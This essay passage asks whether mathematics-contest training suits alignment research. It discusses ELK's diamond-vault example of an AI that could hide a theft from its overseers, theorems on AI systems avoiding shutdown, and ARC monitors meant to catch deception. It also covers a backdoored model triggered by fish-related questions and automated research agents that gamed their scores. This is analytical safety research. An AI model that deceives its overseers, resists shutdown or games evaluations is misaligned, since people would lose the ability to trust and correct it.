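In Wentworth's story, Alice fails to solve a real problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the best example of a competition-trained researcher turning a vague worry about AI into a stated problem. Christiano, an IMO silver medallist, wrote it up with two colleagues at his Alignment Research Center (ARC).

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video will look good to them.

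Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it sits in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera is showing a picture, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. The problem is how to train the system to report this.

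The obvious approach is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

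| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tapes a bad photo over the lens | An obvious fake | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera perfectly | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and the two reporters agree in those cases, so training gives no reason to prefer the honest one. Training can even favour the human simulator, which scores better by reproducing people's labelling mistakes.

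The question "is this AI system lying to us?" leaves several choices open, and Christiano and colleagues made each of them. They avoided defining a lie by asking only about plain facts in the outside world, like the location of a diamond. They wanted a method that would work for any system, however its predictor reasoned. They accepted a description of a possible failure as evidence, without requiring anyone to build the failing system. People would use the answer to choose the AI's actions, so a method that usually worked was not enough.

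Christiano and colleagues wrote that many researchers had described similar problems in the previous ten years, and that their own main contribution was to discuss the problem, the possible approaches and the difficulty more precisely. This is still problem finding, because most of the work of finding a problem can be stating an old worry so that others can work on it.

### 197 proposals

ARC worked on ELK as a game between a builder and a breaker, often with the same person playing both. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then changes the proposal, and the game continues until the breaker can't think of another such world.

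In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals for ELK. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, anyone whose proposal survived all the known counterexamples would get at least $5,000, and an especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. One purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change when the world changes, even if the video does not. This should expose a human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a dishonest reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers will then vary enough to earn the reward but still have nothing to do with the diamond.

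Another idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answer. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can see it happen. The human simulator's answer then flips from "no" to "yes", although the theft is almost identical to the one before. But to penalise the flip, the trainer needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. That fails if the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, because adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning.

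The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, gave prizes to 32 and honourable mentions to 24, and paid out $274,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that ARC had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC was surprised by how many people had the same ideas, and it could sort about 90% of the entries into fewer than 20 types.

The convergence bears on how much a field gains from extra solvers. Stating the problem well attracted many able people within weeks, which general worry about deceptive AI had not done. But later entrants mostly thought of the same ideas as the first few. The short deadline may explain some of this overlap, since entrants with six weeks will try the obvious ideas first.

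After about nine months working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of solving it completely at perhaps one in three. ARC's approach later came to depend on an open problem in mathematics. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers still lacked an exact definition of ELK, and supplied one.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. Their example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from station reports. If nobody measures sunshine, the trainers can't reward the system for being right about sunshine, only for giving answers they would judge to be right. Such training could still produce an honest system by luck, and the proof doesn't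 rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings. ARC had suspected as much in 2022, when it told entrants in its prize rules that better data would probably not be enough.

Researchers had voiced the worry behind ELK for a decade before it became a problem that strangers could work on, in 2021. It took until 2026 to become a problem that supports a proof. ELK was badly stated by IMO standards when ARC offered money for it. It had no known solution and no marking scheme, and ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls in awarding the prizes.

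### What ELK says about contest training

ELK is a counterexample to the strongest claim against contest winners, that their training leaves them unable to find problems in a field like alignment. It also suggests how the training might help. The diamond puzzle is short and self-contained, and a proposed solution can be refuted within minutes. The Alignment Research Center said in a hiring post that it could almost always rule out an algorithm without running experiments, so its researchers worked mostly with pen and paper. Someone who had spent years on olympiad problems would be comfortable working this way, and might be unusually good at turning a vague worry into a puzzle of this kind.

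A taste for puzzles whose solutions can be judged quickly could also bias researchers, leading them to pick the part of alignment that makes a good puzzle and neglect the rest. Whether Christiano and colleagues did this depends on whether ELK is as central to alignment as they believed, and people still disagree about that.

One case can't show much more. Christiano had done years of alignment research by 2021, which probably taught him more about which questions matter than the IMO did. He also had two co-authors and a decade of earlier discussion to draw on. People who never entered a contest may have written equally good problem statements. A useful comparison would take the problem statements that alignment researchers have built on and count how many were written by people with competition training and how many by equally able people without it.

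ARC's hiring also shows how the need for solvers depends on having a question. ARC had two research staff and a stated problem, and it asked for people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. Applicants needed no research background. A contest record is very relevant to a job like that.

### What employers ask for

Other employers mostly say they already have enough questions. In 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others about the people they needed. It sorted researchers into three types. Connectors open new agendas by linking theory to experiments, Iterators run experiments quickly and well within an agenda, and Amplifiers manage people and projects so that others get more done.

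| Kind of work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had long backlogs of experiments. Small organisations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and did not want a second. One of the MATS staff who wrote up the interviews said many people asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to look after them, and only one or two Connectors. When asked about hiring someone for big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people have big ideas that are bad.

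If these employers are right, alignment most needs strong problem solvers, and a medallist who can also write good code should easily be useful. The medal does not show that they can run messy experiments, but an employer can test that with a trial task.

However, vacancies at existing organisations are a poor measure of what the whole field lacks. One reader of the MATS findings said that asking these organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company wants only one, but that hire matters more than any other. Suppose ten teams each have an agenda and want five more Iterators. They will report 50 vacancies for Iterators and none for Connectors, even if all ten agendas are mistaken and the field badly needs a new one. MATS said it had deliberately avoided commenting on what new organisations would need.

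The funders MATS interviewed also preferred proposals within a few existing directions to many speculative new ones, though funders might be expected to notice the gap. They may have seen a lot of bad agendas. Wentworth would say they were funding researchers like Bob. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers.

Several growing organisations also told MATS that people with vision and research taste tended to be worse at compromise. This may be another selection effect, since organisations will put up with stubbornness only from researchers with excellent taste.

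In the last three months of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. MATS thought that training people to set research agendas might now do more good than training people to carry them out.

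It described research taste as perhaps the most "essential and elusive" skill to develop. Teams had too few senior people to supervise others, so they looked for recruits who could scope a project and set priorities without constant guidance. Commenting on the findings, the interviewer added that the large companies now wanted Iterators with extremely good research taste, or something between an Iterator and a Connector. This makes the job market less promising for someone whose main evidence of ability is a contest record.

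These are impressions from a small number of interviews, and MATS did not present them as a quantitative study. MATS also changed its definition of a Connector from someone who linked theory to experiments in 2024 to someone who created an entirely new research paradigm in 2025, so some of the apparent rise in demand could reflect the grander definition. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, the interviewer said MATS had not formally checked, but thought the predictions had been right about the general direction.

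## Whether mathematical training leads to formal overreach

A mathematician who starts a new research agenda in alignment has to turn a worry about AI into a statement precise enough to prove. One fear is that contest winners will do this badly without noticing.

Suppose a company asks a mathematician whether its AI system lies. The question is vague, so the mathematician defines a lying system as one whose answers change when someone rewords the question. The mathematician then proves that a certain kind of training removes all such changes, and tells the company that its system will be honest. The proof is correct, but a system that tells the same lie however the question is worded would also count as honest under this definition.

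Nobody could prove anything about the vague question without first replacing it with a precise one, but it was a mistake to report the answer to the precise question as if it settled the vague one. This mistake is formal overreach, which means drawing conclusions about real AI systems from a mathematical result whose assumptions those systems do not meet. Here the false assumption was that liars are inconsistent.

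Contests could encourage formal overreach, because contestants never have to ask what a question is for. To see whether anything like this has happened in alignment, we have to look at the mathematics alignment researchers have produced.

### Most goals favour staying switched on

Many alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to resist shutdown whatever their goals are, because a system that is off can't achieve much. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this intuition into theorems. Its lead author was Alex Turner, the PhD student whose grant Habryka had recommended that year.

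Suppose an AI system has two possible moves. The first shuts it down for good. The second takes it to a corridor with three rooms, where it must choose one and stay forever. If each of the four end states is equally likely to carry the highest reward, a system that always makes the best move will avoid shutdown with a probability of 3/4, because three of the four follow from the second move.

The argument also works if we know the rewards. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1, so the system does best by shutting down. Of the 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four end states, six give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to one of the rooms. So for any such set of rewards, staying on is best under most rearrangements, even if shutting down was best under the original one.

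Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown in a toy environment much like this one. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the lower bound to three-quarters. With 1,000 rooms in the corridor, the share would be 1,000 in 1,001. The sequel suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

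Turner and colleagues also defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of the power a system has in a given state is

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of (V − R).

V is the total reward the system can expect from that state if it acts optimally, R is the reward for the state itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the system values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The average is over all the goals it might have. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. In the corridor it can pick the best of three rewards, so its power is 3/4.

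Turner and colleagues found that the move that gives more power is not always the best one. In one small environment they built, it is best only a third of the time, because for most goals it is a detour.

### What trained networks lack

The theorems are about systems that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states that they can observe completely. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with every rearrangement counted equally. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that developers usually try to specify good ones. They also cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. But they expected the main conclusions to apply to trained systems, and conjectured that optimal systems would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

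In an online discussion, another alignment researcher told Turner that it was a mistake to think about optimal behaviour at all, because the optimal human would be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner replied that physicists also start with simplified models, such as a spherical cow rolling down a hill. The critic answered that Turner had in effect given the cow infinite weight, so that the hill was falling into the cow. Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that the critic was right, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful.

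Turner also came to think that the theorems mistakenly treat the reward as the system's goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that training doesn't generally produce a system that wants reward. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot might end up seeking trash without caring about the reward. If so, even with a correct count of reward functions, we wouldn't know which goals training will produce.

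He has since called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them. He objects to inferring that training will probably produce a system with some property because most possible systems have it. For example, a network might learn to add from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong, so a counting argument would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice, such networks do well on sums they haven't seen.

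Turner says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. By then he was also worried that activists and lobbyists were making policy proposals in Washington based on unsound arguments about AI. He still likes both papers, though, and thinks the sequel has a chance of applying to realistic systems, because instead of perfect play it requires only that changing a system's goal, or some other setting, can redirect its choices.

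### Ninety-seven ways to count sheep

The philosopher David Thorstad found a different gap. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the system does things like counting sheep and can never leave. Suppose that the first move in the corridor example now leads to 97 such states, out of 100 end states in total. The same reasoning then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

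If that conclusion is right, telling an AI about Dreamland would be an easy way to make it safe. Someone who rejects it will presumably say that a sensible system would treat all 97 states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the system would do, and the original argument also relied on counting them.

I find this the most instructive objection because no proof can settle whether shutdown should count as one state or 97. Whoever builds the model has to decide that first, whereas a contest problem would state the number.

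Thorstad also doubts that rearranged rewards tell us much about a trained system. People who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could in principle have had the opposite preference, but their preference isn't just luck, because their upbringing shaped what they value. Training also shapes what an AI system values. And even a system that wants power may not be willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad finds money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it.

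The charge is partly true of Turner and colleagues, who made a vague question precise, answered it, and expected the answer to apply more widely than it did. But they stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to find the problem, and they warned readers not to treat the theorems as a proof about real AI.

### MIRI's market for mathematical claims

For years, agent foundations was MIRI's main research programme. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* describes the institute as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new methods that have a firmer theoretical basis than today's machine learning. Its researchers therefore worked on basic confusions about reasoning and agency, hoping that understanding them better would help with many dangers at once.

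Their best-known result is logical induction, from 2016, which deals with uncertainty about mathematics. If nobody has calculated some far-off digit of π, the sensible probability that it is a 7 is one in ten. But standard probability theory assumes that you already know all the logical consequences of what you believe, so it allows only 0 or 1, even though you don't know which is correct.

MIRI's method avoids this problem by using an imaginary market in which the traders are computer programs. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the probability the method assigns to the claim. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" sell for 30 cents across a long series of digits. If only a tenth of them pay out, a program that sells them all will make about 20 cents per share. The method sets prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited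 profits while risking only a limited amount, so the price has to settle at around 10 cents.

The same rule applies when a series of claims are all true but take a long time to prove. A program that detects the pattern can buy each claim cheaply and wait for the proof. To stop the program from profiting forever, the market has to learn to price later claims in the series close to $1 before anyone has proved them.

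This was an achievement, since people had talked about being reasonable under mathematical uncertainty without being able to define it exactly. But the procedure is much too slow for practical use, and it doesn't describe how a neural network reasons.

### What a good proof told a funder

The funder Open Philanthropy found this research especially difficult to evaluate. In 2016 it organised reviews of five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous two years, all of them on agent foundations. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the funder's technical advisers thought the agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other directions. They agreed that it was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative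 AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because of MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem and the chance that its research would improve.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes one of the reasons for it. A machine learning researcher, whom at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated as outstanding, had given logical induction a very positive review.

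The funder had doubted both whether MIRI could do excellent technical work and whether alignment needed that work. The good review was strong evidence on the first point but much weaker evidence on the second, which was the advisers' main concern in 2016. A funder who can judge the quality of proofs but not their relevance will be tempted to rely on their quality, and could end up overestimating how much the mathematics matters to alignment.

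MIRI's leaders later stopped funding this kind of research. People who discussed the decision understood the leaders to believe that the research probably wouldn't produce many useful results. One of those people agreed about MIRI's own projects but remained hopeful about newer work in agent foundations. Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking personally, takes a kinder view and calls the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time".

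These judgements are compatible, because the research could be worth trying in 2015 and not worth continuing once deep learning had advanced faster than the theory. MIRI was betting that the theory would be ready in time and would apply to the systems people were building. It didn't claim that logical induction made any AI system safe, so this isn't a clear case of formal overreach.

At least one early contributor to agent foundations now thinks the field has little connection with aligning the AI systems in development, and said so in a discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. The contributor still considers it extremely enjoyable mathematics and philosophy, but doesn't want anyone to oversell it.

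### From a diamond to a matrix

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved towards mathematics more gradually. Its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) began with the worry that an AI system might know about a theft and not report it. According to its 2023 notice *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, the team had spent most of the previous year trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which give good reasons for an estimate without proving it.

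Such an argument can be used to estimate how often a number and the number two places later are both prime. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. With no other information, we might assume that the two numbers' chances of being prime are independent, which makes the chance that both are prime about one in 190. But a large prime has to be odd, so the number two places later is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and changes the estimate to one in 95. Similar reasoning about division by 3 changes it to about one in 127, and with all the corrections of this kind it comes to roughly one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts.

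The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted arguments that a machine could check, as it can check a proof, but that new information could still overturn. Its method is to assume that quantities are independent until someone finds a connection between them, and then to revise the estimate. A correct proof never needs revising, but proofs about large neural networks may be impossible to find.

ARC hoped to use such an argument to explain why a network does well on its training data. If the network later behaves normally for an abnormal reason, the explanation should no longer apply, and that would be a warning. In the diamond example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. After a clever theft, it shows the same picture for a different reason, and this kind of monitor might detect the change even if no person could.

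The research soon ran into concrete problems in mathematics and computer science, including some about filling in missing entries of a matrix. ARC described the matrix problems as unusually difficult, self-contained and well posed. It wanted people with a strong theoretical background, whether or not they had worked on alignment, and its interviews included a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles.

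Each step on this path makes the question more precise but adds an assumption that could fail. Solving a matrix problem helps with deceptive AI only if the solution leads to a workable theory of heuristic arguments, the theory applies to real networks, and the warnings catch the deceptions that matter. As an illustration, if each of these conditions had a 50% chance of being met, a perfect solution to the matrix problem would have a one in eight chance of helping in this way.

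ARC took some precautions. Its staff spent a significant part of their time deciding which research to prioritise, discussed this at weekly meetings, and wanted recruits to join in. It has also been open about how much remains to be done.

ARC paused hiring in January 2024. The original question was still unsettled in 2026, and no one seems to have published a heuristic argument establishing that a large language model reports honestly. Slow progress isn't overreach, however. ARC would be overreaching only if it presented a theorem about matrices as a solution to deception.

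### When the definition is the discovery

All three programmes spent much of their effort on definitions. Critics can see this as a retreat from the real problem, but it can also be a form of problem finding.

In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement was provable, but they had no exact definition of such a procedure. Alan Turing supplied one, an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that no such machine could decide this for every statement. His definition also started a subject that people still study.

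One of the people discussing *What just happened* thought that intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need absurd simplifications. A defender of agent foundations replied that physics must have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and mathematical thinking before Turing, but admitted that some fields have stayed messy. It is hard to distinguish a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet, which is a good reason to let some people try, but not to expect them to succeed.

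We can test a definition by trying it on cases its author didn't have in mind. Turner and colleagues did this to empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its future. In one simple environment, its value depends on whether you look an odd or an even number of steps ahead, which makes no sense for a measure of control. Thorstad's Dreamland does something similar to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. But he could construct it only because they had said exactly what they were counting, and it is much harder to find a counterexample to a vague warning that AI will want power.

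People who do no mathematics also replace hard questions with easy ones, as the mathematician did with the lying AI. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad uses this answer to support his claim that language models are much less likely to take a badly stated goal too literally. However, what a chatbot says about an imaginary situation is poor evidence of what a far more capable system would do in a real one, so he has answered an easier question.

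Yudkowsky made a more general point in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from around the start of 2014. He said that after 1,000 draws from a barrel without a failure, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel. But he thought a superintelligent system would operate in such different conditions that we could learn little about it from earlier tests. Test results depend on assumptions, like theorems, but experimenters are less likely than mathematicians to write them down.

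### Whether contests are to blame

None of these cases shows that contest training causes overreach. Christiano won an IMO medal and led ARC's theory team, but we can't infer from his biography why the team chose its approach, or what he would have chosen without contest training.

Turner instead blames the literature for his own mistake. Researchers in reinforcement learning had long said that the purpose of training was to make systems maximise reward, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the founding texts of AI alignment, repeated the idea, which Turner says misled him. He accepted a question as others had stated it, a habit critics fear contests teach, but he picked up this question from the literature.

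In the transcript, Jacob Steinhardt, who had been on MIT's Putnam team, gives an early warning about recruiting mathematicians. Muehlhauser had said that technical work attracted very intelligent people. Steinhardt objected that different people have different skills, and that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work. He also argued against relying entirely on formal proofs to make AI safe. One sceptical contestant doesn't rule out that contest training encourages formal overreach, but his views show that people with this training don't all think alike.

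Weak feedback is a more promising explanation. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one reader quoted the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly check them against reality. This would apply to philosophers as much as to mathematicians. Turner's theorems were about optimal systems, which don't exist, so no experiment could quickly show that he was on the wrong track.

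Isolation could also play a part. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research increasingly takes place in companies and non-profits instead of universities. A small group with shared assumptions may go a long time without meeting anyone who questions them.

A researcher whom MIRI used to support gave an explanation of this kind in reply to Wentworth. The researcher thinks MIRI made important progress but missed the chance to make much more, and describes it as poorly organised, too much of an echo chamber, and too proud to engage properly with earlier research. The researcher still thinks any serious approach to alignment needs the broad aims of agent foundations, and wants mathematicians to work alongside experimenters who test their hypotheses. The researcher's own programme has plenty of room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on fairly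 concrete problems, even if they contribute little to the concepts.

The explanations have different consequences for hiring. If contests cause formal overreach, an alignment organisation should prefer mathematicians without medals to equally able ones with them. If mathematical training in general causes it, medals are irrelevant, and the organisation should have mathematicians work with people from other backgrounds. If the cause is weak feedback or isolation, new recruits will probably make the same mistakes as existing staff until the organisation changes how it works.

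Researchers could test the first explanation fairly easily. They could give medallists and equally able mathematicians without medals the same theorem and a description of a real AI system that breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, then ask what the theorem implies about the system. If contest training encourages overreach, the medallists should miss the broken assumption more often. But they might miss it less often, because contestants also practise checking whether a theorem's conditions hold.

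## What AI problem solving leaves for people to do

Until recently, anyone with a hard, well-stated problem had to find a very able person to solve it. In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam. An investor then gave the same problems to four other leading models, and all four scored 42 out of 42.

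On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial results for 372 open problems in research mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions, and estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent. Mathematicians had spent decades writing down open problems, so OpenAI didn't have to work out what to ask. Alignment researchers have no comparable list that they agree on.

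A few weeks earlier, 25 Fields medallists had objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to reliably mean that someone had a new insight, and other mathematicians would spend years simplifying and teaching it. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will leave no time for that work.

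Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, replies that some mathematicians, including him, want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and that there is nothing wrong with this temperament. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, did not sign either. The dispute matters less in alignment, where a method that works is valuable even if people learned little by finding it. But people have to know that the method works, which may be hard if nobody understands it.

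It is now unclear which skills to look for when recruiting alignment researchers. Contest skill may become less valuable and problem finding more so. AI may also take over problem finding. Or AI may produce so much research that there are too few people who can spot the false steps in it.

### Nine copies of Claude

An IMO jury already has the answers, so a contestant's score is useful only as evidence of the contestant's ability. It still provides that evidence, as long as nobody cheats. But medallists were best suited to tasks that someone else had fully specified, and those are the tasks AI now does best. Employers therefore have less reason to pay for that ability, however reliably a medal shows it.

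Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an April 2026 experiment that shows how this might look in alignment. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the student would reach 90% at its full capability. A training method's score is the share of that gap it closes. Human researchers closed 23%, which would bring the student to about 67%. AI agents closed 97%, which would bring it to about 89%, and they cost about $18,000.

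The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains that each got a deliberately vague starting direction, a shared forum and access to a server that scored its attempts. People had chosen both the problem and how to score it. The article also reports that the results disappeared in production, which suggests that the agents had become very good at something narrower than Anthropic wanted.

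Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without overfitting. The agents also raised their scores in ways nobody anticipated. If a company gave such agents the bad definition of lying from the last section, which counts only inconsistent answers as lies, it might soon have a model that tells the same lie every time.

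An August paper with the same title, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had more encouraging results. Agents worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, and their best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate audit with longer conversations, so automated research can produce methods that work outside its own benchmark. But the agents seem to have been assigned the ten failures, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed a new kind of failure themselves.

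### More ideas than anyone can test

AI can write a research proposal in minutes, but testing it may take a team months. As ideas become easier to produce, the bottleneck in research is likely to move to later stages, such as testing and checking.

If it does, a laboratory will have little reason to hire someone just to think of more hypotheses, but it may still need people to choose among them. A team that can test five ideas has to reject 15 out of 20 or 95 out of 100, and the second choice is much easier to get wrong. Choosing which ideas to test is part of problem finding, and it may be what MATS's interviewees had in mind when they predicted more demand for Connectors.

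### A coin toss between proposals

AI might learn to make these choices too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which alignment proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated 93 proposals for Anthropic's fellowship programme, then used such questions to write 135 new proposals for experiments.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had held a separate discussion.

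| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All researchers, before discussion | 53% |
| Researchers with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final benchmark | 77% |
| Best AI model on those 92 pairs | 60% |

Working alone, experienced safety researchers agreed about which proposal was better barely more often than chance. This may be partly because one model wrote all the proposals and the worst had already been filtered out, so those left were closer in quality. The researchers also had only about six minutes alone with each proposal, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Still, the result fits Yudkowsky's complaint that hardly anyone can recognise good alignment work, or at least the weaker claim that people disagree about which work is good.

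The 77% is higher because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher was highly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did worse than people even on these clear cases, and none of the other 18 models clearly beat chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, much worse than guessing. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Critics worry that contests teach students to accept a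 question as given, and these models seem to do the same.

The researchers tended to choose the proposal that models rated as more novel and less tractable. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that alignment researchers always prefer easy problems, but preferring a hard project takes no effort when someone else would have to carry it out.

Baig and colleagues also describe a small blind trial from December 2025. They generated 40 proposals with AI, picked two, and entered them in a real selection round against proposals by professional safety researchers. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that AI had written either. The 37th place is a respectable result for a system that is now a year old, but people had chosen that proposal from the 40, and rankings this noisy are weak evidence about any single proposal.

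### The missing experiments

A second study asked models to plan the rest of a project that people had started. In *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, Roytburg and Shi (2026) took four alignment papers and hid everything except the main finding. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments each, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether any proposals matched the hidden experiments. Together, the models' proposals matched all eight hidden experiments for one paper and two of seven for another.

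The harder paper was about a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. It seemed safe in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The models that Roytburg and Shi tested proposed the obvious next steps, such as changing the proportion of poisonous recipes. None of them connected the finding with inoculation prompting, as the paper's researchers had. In this known safety technique, developers train a model on bad behaviour while explicitly instructing it to behave badly, so that it will behave well without the instruction. The paper's researchers showed that the right cue could still bring out the bad behaviour. When Roytburg and Shi revealed one of the inoculation experiments, three of the best models found the closest remaining one in only about a quarter of their runs.

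This does not establish a limit on what AI can invent. The models' other proposals for the fish paper were sensible, and a different team of people might also have missed the link. Four papers is a small sample, and the most capable models did not do best. The task also began after the hardest part of problem finding, because people had already chosen the subject and obtained a surprising result.

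*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the earlier stage on a much larger scale. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared. So the models were better at finding a field's general directions than at turning them into plans, the reverse of the division of labour many people expect.

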